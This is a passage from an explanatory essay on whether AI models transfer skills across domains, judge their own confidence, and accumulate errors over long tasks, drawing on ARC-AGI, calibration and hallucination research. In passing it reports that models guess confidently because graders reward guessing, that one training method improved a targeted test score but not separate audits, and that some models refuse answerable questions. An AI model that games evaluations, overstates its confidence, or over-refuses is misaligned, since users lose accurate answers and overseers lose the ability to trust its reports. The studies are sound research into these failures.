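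D = C + (B − A), counting round a cycle of 12

The prompt never states the gap B − A, so the model has to infer it. The researchers separated the part of the model's activations that depended on A and B together from the parts that depended on each month alone. In the middle layers, this joint part varied mainly with the gap. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed it and recovered when they replaced it with the corresponding part from prompts about hours. When they used activations from the prompts about hours to represent a longer gap, the model's answer tended to move to a later month.

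So the model seems to represent intervals in a way that isn't specific to hours or months. That is hard to explain if it only learned which words go together in sentences about time. But a shared representation did not make it good at the task, since it ranked the right month first only 62.2% of the time.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, tested whether worked examples from one subject help a model with another. They took six sets of problems, including school arithmetic, formal logic and puzzles from law school entrance exams, and put solved problems from one set into the prompt before a question from another. On its own, Gemma-3-27B solved 77.7% of a set of puzzles about putting objects in order. It solved 90.0% after reading examples of proofs from stated rules. In one case, the model at first left out a link in a chain of reasoning,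 then included it after seeing an example with a similar chain.

The smallest Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, often did worse with examples than without them. Its accuracy on one set of logic problems fell from 93.0% to 65.4% after it read solved puzzles about ordering. The researchers had picked those examples because they shared words with the question. When they picked examples by overall similarity of meaning, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points. Surface resemblances apparently distracted the small model, as the sceptic would predict, but examples hurt larger models less often.

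These gains may not all come from transfer of a structure, because a worked example also shows the model how to set out its steps, whatever the subject. Yan and colleagues picked examples by comparing the activity of neurons that behave similarly in both subjects. With arithmetic examples chosen this way, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of logic problems rose from 56.3% to about 63%. Using randomly chosen neurons to pick the examples still raised accuracy to 60.3%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on finding the right neurons. Neither team tested the leading models of 2026.

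### Right answers that rest on a shortcut

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. He was responding to small movements that questioners unknowingly made when the count reached the right number. Melanie Mitchell uses the story as a warning in her interview with Quanta Magazine, where she calls AI "alien intelligence" and recommends studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. A system that gives a right answer may have found it by a method that fails when an irrelevant detail changes.

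Mitchell's group tested this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that are like the ARC puzzles but simpler. It has 30 puzzles for each of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve each puzzle and state the rule they had found. The researchers then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong.

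When the models received the grids as tables of numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved up to 77.1% of the puzzles, compared with 73.0% for people, who saw pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved up to 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 up to 60.2%. But the best models' rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by code number and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the researchers happened to number the colours.

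Claude's rule did fit the examples, and Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect. Many rules will fit any small set of examples. People mostly agree on which one to try first, and a user who teaches by example relies on that agreement. Suppose an insurer shows a model five fraudulent claims and asks it to find more like them. If all five happen to have high file numbers, the model needs to ignore this as readily as a human investigator would.

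The researchers had people's rules only for puzzles those people had solved, which weakens the comparison with models. A model's stated rule might also differ from how it reached its answer, although the rule matched the answer in over 90% of the cases the team checked. The results with pictures also complicate the sceptic's view. Without programming tools, o3 solved only about 6% of the puzzles presented as images, but the models often produced a rule that captured the right concept and then failed to draw the answer. Accuracy alone therefore understated their ability.

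Scores on harder puzzles of this kind have since risen quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of grid puzzles that people can solve without training. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's competition solved 91.25% of the private test, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, adds that the system worked offline and used open-source AI. These scores measure only whether the answers are right, not what rules the systems used, so they don't resolve Mitchell's objection. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small presumably had little knowledge of other subjects, which suggests that a system can learn to solve many of these puzzles without much transfer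 from other domains.

### When a new rule overrides the usual one

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks with one assumption changed. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where 27 + 62 makes 100. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. Models usually still did better than guessing, so they had learned something more general than a list of sums, but they did best under the conditions most common in text.

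Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found a similar drop with letter puzzles, such as "if 'abc' becomes 'abd', what does 'ijk' become?" (the answer is 'ijl'). When the puzzles used a reordered alphabet, people still did well, but GPT models got much worse. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the new puzzles required the model to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which GPT-4 did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. It seems to have understood the analogy but miscounted positions when working without code.

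The researcher François Chollet designed a harder test of learning new rules, ARC-AGI-3, which uses games without instructions. A player has to experiment to discover the rules and the goal, then plan how to win. When Chollet (2026) introduced the test in March, people could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored below 1%.

"People could solve every game" means that some people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* appears to show, in its game-by-game results, that only two of the 12 people who tried one game finished all its levels. Most individuals would therefore score below 100%.

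ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why the two models scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. The analysis covered 160 game runs, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The models often noticed what an action did but failed to work out the general rule behind it. They also mistook new games for ones they knew from training, which is an unusual failure of transfer because the model carries over too much. A person would make the same error if they took an unfamiliar board game for draughts and kept trying to jump over pieces.

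Memory also mattered a great deal. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. The official test did not let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. When OpenAI turned on one setting that kept this reasoning and another that condensed long conversations, the score tripled. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

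ARC Prize now reports scores under both conditions. In the standard condition, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, the model provider's own system preserves earlier reasoning. The table gives each model's best score under each condition. Scores for the first model come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and scores for the other two come from Faisal.

| Model | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
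|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with notes only, at 81.2%. GPT-6 Astra also needed few attempts to learn a game when it had access to its earlier reasoning. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median member of the public who completed the level, out of a group of about 500. It invented a shorthand in its notes for the rules and the positions of objects.

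These results are strong evidence against the claim that models can only handle situations like those in their training. The remaining gap between the two columns shows how much a model's success with new rules can depend on the software around it. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The games also don't separately test the difficulty of the ten-hour clock, where a well-practised rule competes with its replacement. A model giving tax advice faces that difficulty when a rule changed last month and the model was trained on thousands of documents that apply the old one. Even if it can learn a new game, it might still revert to the old tax rule halfway through a long calculation.

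### Methods that models have carried between fields

Transfer is most valuable when someone sees that a method from one field solves a problem in another. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a small case from work with Freek Witteveen on the limits of quantum proof checking. They had a matrix E(θ) that changed with a parameter θ, and needed to control how close its largest eigenvalue could stay to 1. GPT-5 made some wrong suggestions first. After about half an hour it suggested studying the function

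Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1 / (1 − λᵢ(θ))

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. This sum becomes enormous when any eigenvalue gets close to 1. It is also a ratio of polynomials, which made it possible to analyse with familiar tools. Aaronson wrote that he would have called the idea clever if a student had suggested it, but allowed that GPT-5 might have seen something similar in its training data.

In February 2026, David Woodruff and colleagues described a transfer between more distant fields, in a collection of research problems they had worked on with Google's Gemini. One problem was a conjecture about Steiner trees, which are the shortest networks that connect a set of points when extra junctions are allowed. The conjecture was that one arrangement of points, among many of a certain kind, has the shortest such network. The model used Kirszbraun's theorem, which comes from a branch of mathematics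 about extending functions. Suppose we can match the points of arrangement A to those of arrangement B without increasing the distance between any two of them. The theorem lets us extend this matching to the whole space, again without increasing any distance. This turns the shortest network for A into a network for B that is no longer than the original, so B never needs a longer network than A.

Woodruff and colleagues list transferring knowledge across disciplines among the techniques that worked, and report that experts guided the model and refined its attempts over many exchanges. These cases show that such transfer happens, but we can't tell how often, because we don't know how many other problems led nowhere. Even so, a theorem about extending functions rarely appears next to Steiner trees, so a system that merely reproduced common combinations of words would be unlikely to bring them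 together.

Models can do this partly because they are trained on so much text. A specialist in networks may never have heard of Kirszbraun's theorem, but a leading model has probably been trained on many mentions of it. The model's achievement was to recognise that the theorem was relevant.

AI has since helped to settle much more famous problems. Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. These results may not be examples of transfer, because a proof can solve a famous problem without borrowing from another field. But ARC Prize's organisers see in them the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration. They now plan to test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

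### Whether trained behaviour carries over

Developers need another sort of transfer when they train a model to behave well, because they can't train it on every situation it will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested such transfer on older Claude models. When they trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behaved well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

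Training on cases that closely resembled the test worked less well, improving the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. The model may have learned to recognise that kind of scenario, much as Claude Sonnet 4 had found a rule about colour numbers that fitted the puzzle. Training that gives reasons may make such a shortcut harder to find, because the same reasons apply to very different cases.

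This success was not typical. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model may therefore be very good at applying mathematics in a new field and still fail to carry the caution it learned in one setting into another. That failure may matter more than the mathematical skill to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a company's accounts.

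### Where transfer is still poor, and how people compare

Premise 3 is no longer true as a general statement about leading models. They can handle most rewordings of short problems, apply a familiar structure to a new subject, and learn the rules of a new game if they can keep track of what they have found out. Transfer is still unreliable when the input is very long or when a small model gets a badly chosen example, and it is often poor for trained character. There is less evidence about how current models perform when a new rule competes with a well-practised one, and good scores on puzzles don't settle that.

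People find transfer hard too. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher and colleagues studied five Brazilian children who sold goods in street markets. The children got 98% of sums right while selling, but only 37% when the researchers gave them similar sums as school exercises. They could add, but had trouble using that skill away from the market.

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The students had already read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of his army along different roads. Only about three in ten used the story without prompting, but most did once the experimenters said it might help. The models in the experiments by Liu and colleagues had something close to this hint, because the worked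 examples came just before the question. Gemini had to find Kirszbraun's theorem among everything it had learned. Without a hint, most of the students failed to make the same kind of connection, even though they had just read the story they needed.

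## Whether a model can tell what it knows from what it does not

When people or models fail to apply what they have learned, the damage depends largely on whether they notice. A junior accountant who has never handled a foreign subsidiary can still do good work if she stops and asks when she comes to one. If she doesn't realise that different rules apply, someone else has to check everything she does.

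Both halves of the sceptical argument depend on whether a model can tell what it knows from what it does not. Reflective knowledge requires some competence at judging one's own answers, so a model without that competence would have animal knowledge at best. Anyone who delegates a task also needs the delegate to know when to stop and ask.

A model might attach the right confidence to its answers, decline to answer when it should, or report how much it knows about a subject, and it could have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a student in an exam may know that her answer is a guess and write it down anyway, because a blank would get no marks.

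### Measuring confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the most common measure in deep learning is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model answers ten questions:

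| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

ECE = (5/10 × 0.10) + (5/10 × 0.20) = 0.15

The model's confidence is too high by 15 percentage points on average. A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. If the model had given all ten answers 60% confidence, its ECE would be 0, because six of the ten were right, but the confidence scores wouldn't help its user find the four wrong answers.

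A score called AUROC measures this other ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and equal confidence in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

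The Brier score reflects both abilities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lower score is better. The ten answers score 0.225, slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get.

### How well models judge their own chances

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some questions required exact calculation, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. Some were unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had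 internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

One volunteer can't tell us much about people in general. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its calibration score matched the winner's to three decimal places. Some other models were reasonably accurate and still did worse than the random guesser, which is better evidence that a model can be accurate without being well calibrated. On the unknowable questions, the best models erred in the safer direction, since they usually gave 25% as their confidence but guessed right more often than that.

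It is harder for a model to predict whether it will succeed at a long piece of work. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Thirteen were later removed because someone had already solved them or they had no clear true-or-false answer. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, or about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine.

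The model's expected calibration error was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. It failed to solve the problem it was most confident about, which it had given a 90% chance. The request may have inflated the forecasts, since the model had to find 100 problems that met the threshold. The model also tended to treat a plausible way of simplifying a problem as nearly a proof.

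But its AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts were useful for ranking the problems. It solved four of the 17 problems for which it forecast at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use such forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to plan a year's work that depends on solving them.

### Declining to answer

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests whether models admit ignorance with a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Each correct answer earns a point, each wrong one loses a point, and declining costs nothing. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model did not get right where it gave a wrong answer:

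hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A model with a hallucination rate of 50% is therefore wrong on half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not half of all questions. In the autumn 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of answers correct and a net score of 46. It must have got about 22% wrong, so its hallucination rate was about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of only 11% and a net score of 54, so it must have got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be safer for acting on answers without checking them.

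The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 88% in late 2025, compared with 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is 4%. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy from the benchmark, but that can hardly explain such a large fall, because the rate excludes questions a model gets right.

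Other developers have sometimes released models that decline to answer less often than their predecessors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and that its rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5.1 gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

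A model can also decline too often. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested small open models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B declined 94% of the questions it should have and fewer than 4% of the others. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half the questions. In the same test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama described 30% falsely and Gemma nearly 59%. The two seem to have known about the same amount but differed in how willing they were to guess.

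### Knowing how much one knows

A lawyer who asks for every precedent on a point needs the model to recognise when it has listed all the ones it knows. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with invented diarists, each of whom had written between one and eight short entries. The researchers trained models on the entries as separate documents, then asked for everything a particular diarist had written. Small models often left entries out or made up extra ones. Larger models that had trained on enough diarists tended to recall the right number.

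Prato and colleagues conclude that these models understood how much they knew. But a model could stop after the last entry without knowing how many there were, just as someone can recite a poem to the end without knowing how many lines it has. A stricter test would ask for the number of entries before the model recited any. The models were also small (at most 3 billion parameters), dated from 2022 and 2023, and had been trained on the same task with other diarists. We can infer little from this about whether a current model could tell the lawyer that its list was complete.

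### Why models state falsehoods confidently

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mainly at OpenAI, gives the leading account. It traces hallucination to pretraining and then to the way people grade models. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

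A pretrained model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern connects a stranger's name with her birthday. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

They also prove that such errors would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. Any language model can double as a judge of statements, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that is bad at telling true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones. For a well-calibrated model, and where there are many more possible falsehoods than truths, the relation is roughly

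share of false statements it writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

when half the statements it has to judge are true.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear in the text many times.

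A model with no idea of someone's birthday can still be perfectly calibrated if it gives every day of the year equal probability. The procedure that picks tokens then selects one date, and the user sees that date but not the model's uncertainty.

Posttraining could teach the model to write "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth could give partial credit. Developers choose between models partly by such scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

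The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t / (1 − t) points. With a probability p of being right, a model that answers can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

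The researchers tested a simple safeguard on 4,326 factual questions to see how grading affects developers' choices. The model answers each question twice and declines if the answers disagree. The table shows GPT-5's average scores.

| Grading | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost nothing, rules not stated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Errors cost 1 point, rules not stated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
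| Errors cost nothing, rules stated | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Errors cost 1 point, rules stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The safeguard seems to make GPT-5 worse under the usual grading (first row), but it helps once the question states the rules, whether or not errors carry a penalty. (When there is no penalty, the model uses its second attempt to pick the better answer and never declines.) Even without the safeguard, GPT-5 scored higher when the question mentioned the penalty, but its judgment was still poor. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

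Artificial Analysis's test already penalises errors, although *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes it as a measure of both recall and abstention, not as a set of questions with stated rules. The improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon shows that a developer can produce a model that declines to answer much more often, but it does not show whether the new grading was the reason. Public grading cannot be the whole explanation for hallucination, because Google and Anthropic compete on many of the same benchmarks and their models differ greatly in how often they guess.

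*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations for hallucination. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a question-answering database with a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to any question it couldn't answer. Both claims can be true because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as a mismatch with the correct answer, and "I don't know" would seem to count as a mismatch. The second explanation is that models hallucinate because they are trained on human ratings, which reward agreement. This training may also explain why some models give up true beliefs when a user challenges them.

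### Signs of error inside the model

Even when a model confidently states a falsehood, its activations may contain signs of the error. In 2025 Gao and colleagues found that the activity of fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in certain layers predicted when a model would hallucinate. If those signs were the same across topics, developers could build one detector for all of them.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether a detector trained to spot a model's wrong answers in one domain also works in others. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and questions from six domains (general trivia, law, finance, science, morality and computer code). They trained a detector on each domain and tried it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on a detector's own domain and 0.563 on other domains. This means that, given one wrong and one right answer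 picked at random, a detector gives the wrong one the higher error score about 78% of the time in its own domain and 56% of the time in other domains, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The scores behind these averages varied widely. Detectors for law and science worked moderately well on each other's questions, scoring about 0.70 and 0.72. In one model, the detector trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, which means it usually rated the right answer as more suspect than the wrong one.

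This suggests that small models have no single internal sign of error that means the same thing across domains. However, the domains differed in task as well as subject. For example, the finance questions asked whether a sentence was positive or negative in tone, while the code questions asked whether a program had a security flaw. If a model made most of its mistakes on one task by answering "yes", a detector could do well there just by recognising "yes", but this would mislead it on another task. The signs of error may therefore depend less on the subject than the results suggest.

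Vaddi and Vaddi also found that switching the neurons off hardly changed how often the models were wrong, so the neurons seem to indicate errors without causing them. Larger models might have more general signs of error. Until someone shows that they do, a law firm shouldn't rely on a detector that its supplier has tested only on trivia.

### Telling what someone believes from what is true

To recognise that it might be wrong, a system has to distinguish between believing something and its being true. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues' KaBLE test checks a simple form of this distinction. The user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models gave it less often when X was false, which looks like a failure to understand what a belief is.

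In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim reported in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* that the difference in models' accuracy between true and false claims depends heavily on the verb used to introduce the claim. They gave ten open models 500 true and 500 false claims in 18 phrasings. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

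The models often seemed to be answering whether X was true instead of the question they were asked. Nguyen and Salim examined a sample of the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. When a model had checked the facts, it answered correctly on 25.1% of the false claims, compared with 75.8% when it had not. Accuracy on false claims, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", was 48.3% with no added instruction, 80.7% with an instruction not to check facts, and 37.2% with an instruction to check them.

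Most of these failures were slips, since the models could usually tell the two questions apart when the prompt pointed out the difference. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, which may behave differently. They also warn that people could use the same instruction to suppress corrections that a user needs. If a patient tells a note-taking assistant that she is certain antibiotics cured her cold, her doctor needs a record of what she believes, and she needs to hear that antibiotics don't work on colds.

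## How errors add up over a long task

A model's wrong answer to a single question usually affects only the person who reads it. In a long task, the model's later steps build on its earlier ones, and often nobody looks at the work until the end. According to premise 4 of the sceptical argument, failures in long tasks build on one another. This could mean only that a longer task has more places to go wrong, which is true of people's work too. It could also mean that each mistake makes the next one more likely, but whether that is true depends on how models behave.

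### A chain of steps

Suppose an agent enters invoices into a company's accounts. It gets each entry right with probability p, and the job succeeds only if every entry is right. For N invoices,

P(success) = p^N

If p is 0.99, the chance of a perfect job falls below one half at 69 invoices. If p is 0.999, it does so at 693. With 500 invoices, an agent with a p of 0.99 has less than a 1% chance of getting everything right, and one with a p of 0.999 has about a 61% chance.

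The calculation makes two assumptions. The chance of a mistake is the same at every step, whatever has happened before, and the agent never repairs a mistake. As Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, mention, the computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.)

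Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If s is the success rate we want, the longest task that achieves it has about

N = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to a model's score on short questions, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times longer. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing down on short tests while the length of work that models can do grows quickly.

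The same arithmetic means that even a slight failure of transfer can ruin a long task. An agent might get 99.9% of ordinary invoices right but only 99% of those in a foreign currency. Few people would notice the difference in a short trial, but it would cut the batch the agent could handle from hundreds of invoices to dozens.

### When an agent can repair its mistakes

For centuries, bookkeepers have used the double-entry method to catch mistakes. They record every transaction in two accounts, and if the totals disagree, they look for the error. This catches an amount mistyped on one side, but not an invoice entered under the wrong heading.

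We can add repair to the simple model. Suppose each step introduces an error with probability q. At every later step, the agent repairs the error with probability r, or the error turns into a failure with probability b, for example because the company pays the wrong amount. Otherwise the error stays where it is. Sooner or later one of the two happens, and the chance that it is a failure is b / (r + b). When q is small, so that errors rarely overlap, the failure rate per step is therefore about

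q × b / (r + b)

The table uses q = 0.01 and b = 0.05. The last column leaves out the delay between an error and the failure it causes.

| Chance of repair per step (r) | Errors that end in failure | Failure rate per step | Steps before success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.01 | about 70 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.005 | about 140 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.0009 | about 760 |

Raising r from 0 to 0.5 cuts the failure rate by a factor of 11. An agent that never repaired its mistakes would have to make only one per 1,100 steps to do as well. So we can't predict how a model will do on a long task from its error rate alone.

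An agent can repair an error only if it notices it, so models' uneven ability to recognise their own mistakes matters a great deal. In programming, a failed test often exposes the error at once. But an invoice filed under the wrong heading looks much like one filed correctly, so r may be close to zero even for an agent that would correct the entry if someone pointed it out.

The people who set the task can also reduce b. If the company holds all payments until the end of the month, a wrong amount can stay in the accounts for weeks without losing the company money. With r at 0.05, lowering b from 0.05 to 0.005 reduces the share of errors that end in failure to 9%, the same share as if b stayed at 0.05 and the agent repaired errors ten times as often.

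This is still a simple model. It assumes that the agent never damages a correct entry while trying to fix a wrong one, and that an old mistake doesn't make new ones more likely.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, and whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they slip while doing it. They therefore gave the model its plan, as a sequence of words, and all the facts it needed, as a list in the prompt. The list contained common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 14 and "river" is −30, the totals after those two words should be 14 and −16.

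The models answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge. The models had the right plan and still failed, so a failure in a long task doesn't by itself show that a model can't reason.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong, so something else must have caused the decline.

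The models' accuracy might have fallen because the text had become long, or because they were reacting to their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers so that it was entirely correct or contained a chosen share of errors. Many models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a perfect record, so length was part of the problem. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, mostly avoided this. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers put more errors into the record, including in the largest models.

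Sinha and colleagues call this effect "self-conditioning". They suggest it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains good examples, because the model continues those too.

Self-conditioning can't explain why so few runs were perfect, because it begins only after a mistake, when the run is already imperfect. The effect matters for work in which an agent could recover, because the first error makes further errors more likely while the agent is trying to fix it. If the agent introduces new errors as fast as it repairs old ones, it may never get back to a correct record.

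Reasoning before answering removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every answer was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reasoning training rewards models for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text plausibly. The models also worked on each turn afresh, without referring to earlier answers in their written reasoning.

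Removing earlier turns from the record also helped models that did not reason. Telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. But forgetting can also hurt an agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its earlier reasoning. An agent working on a long task needs to keep what it has discovered and discard what it got wrong, so it must be able to tell them apart.

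Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. The researchers gave each model a batch of words and looked for the largest batch it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model could handle more than about six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every addition carried the same risk of error, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

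The models tested were from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work that people delegate. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real-world tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and may have several good plans. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one on online shopping. The stronger version of premise 4, that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, is therefore true of some models but doesn't seem to be a permanent feature of the technology.

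### Measuring tasks by how long people need

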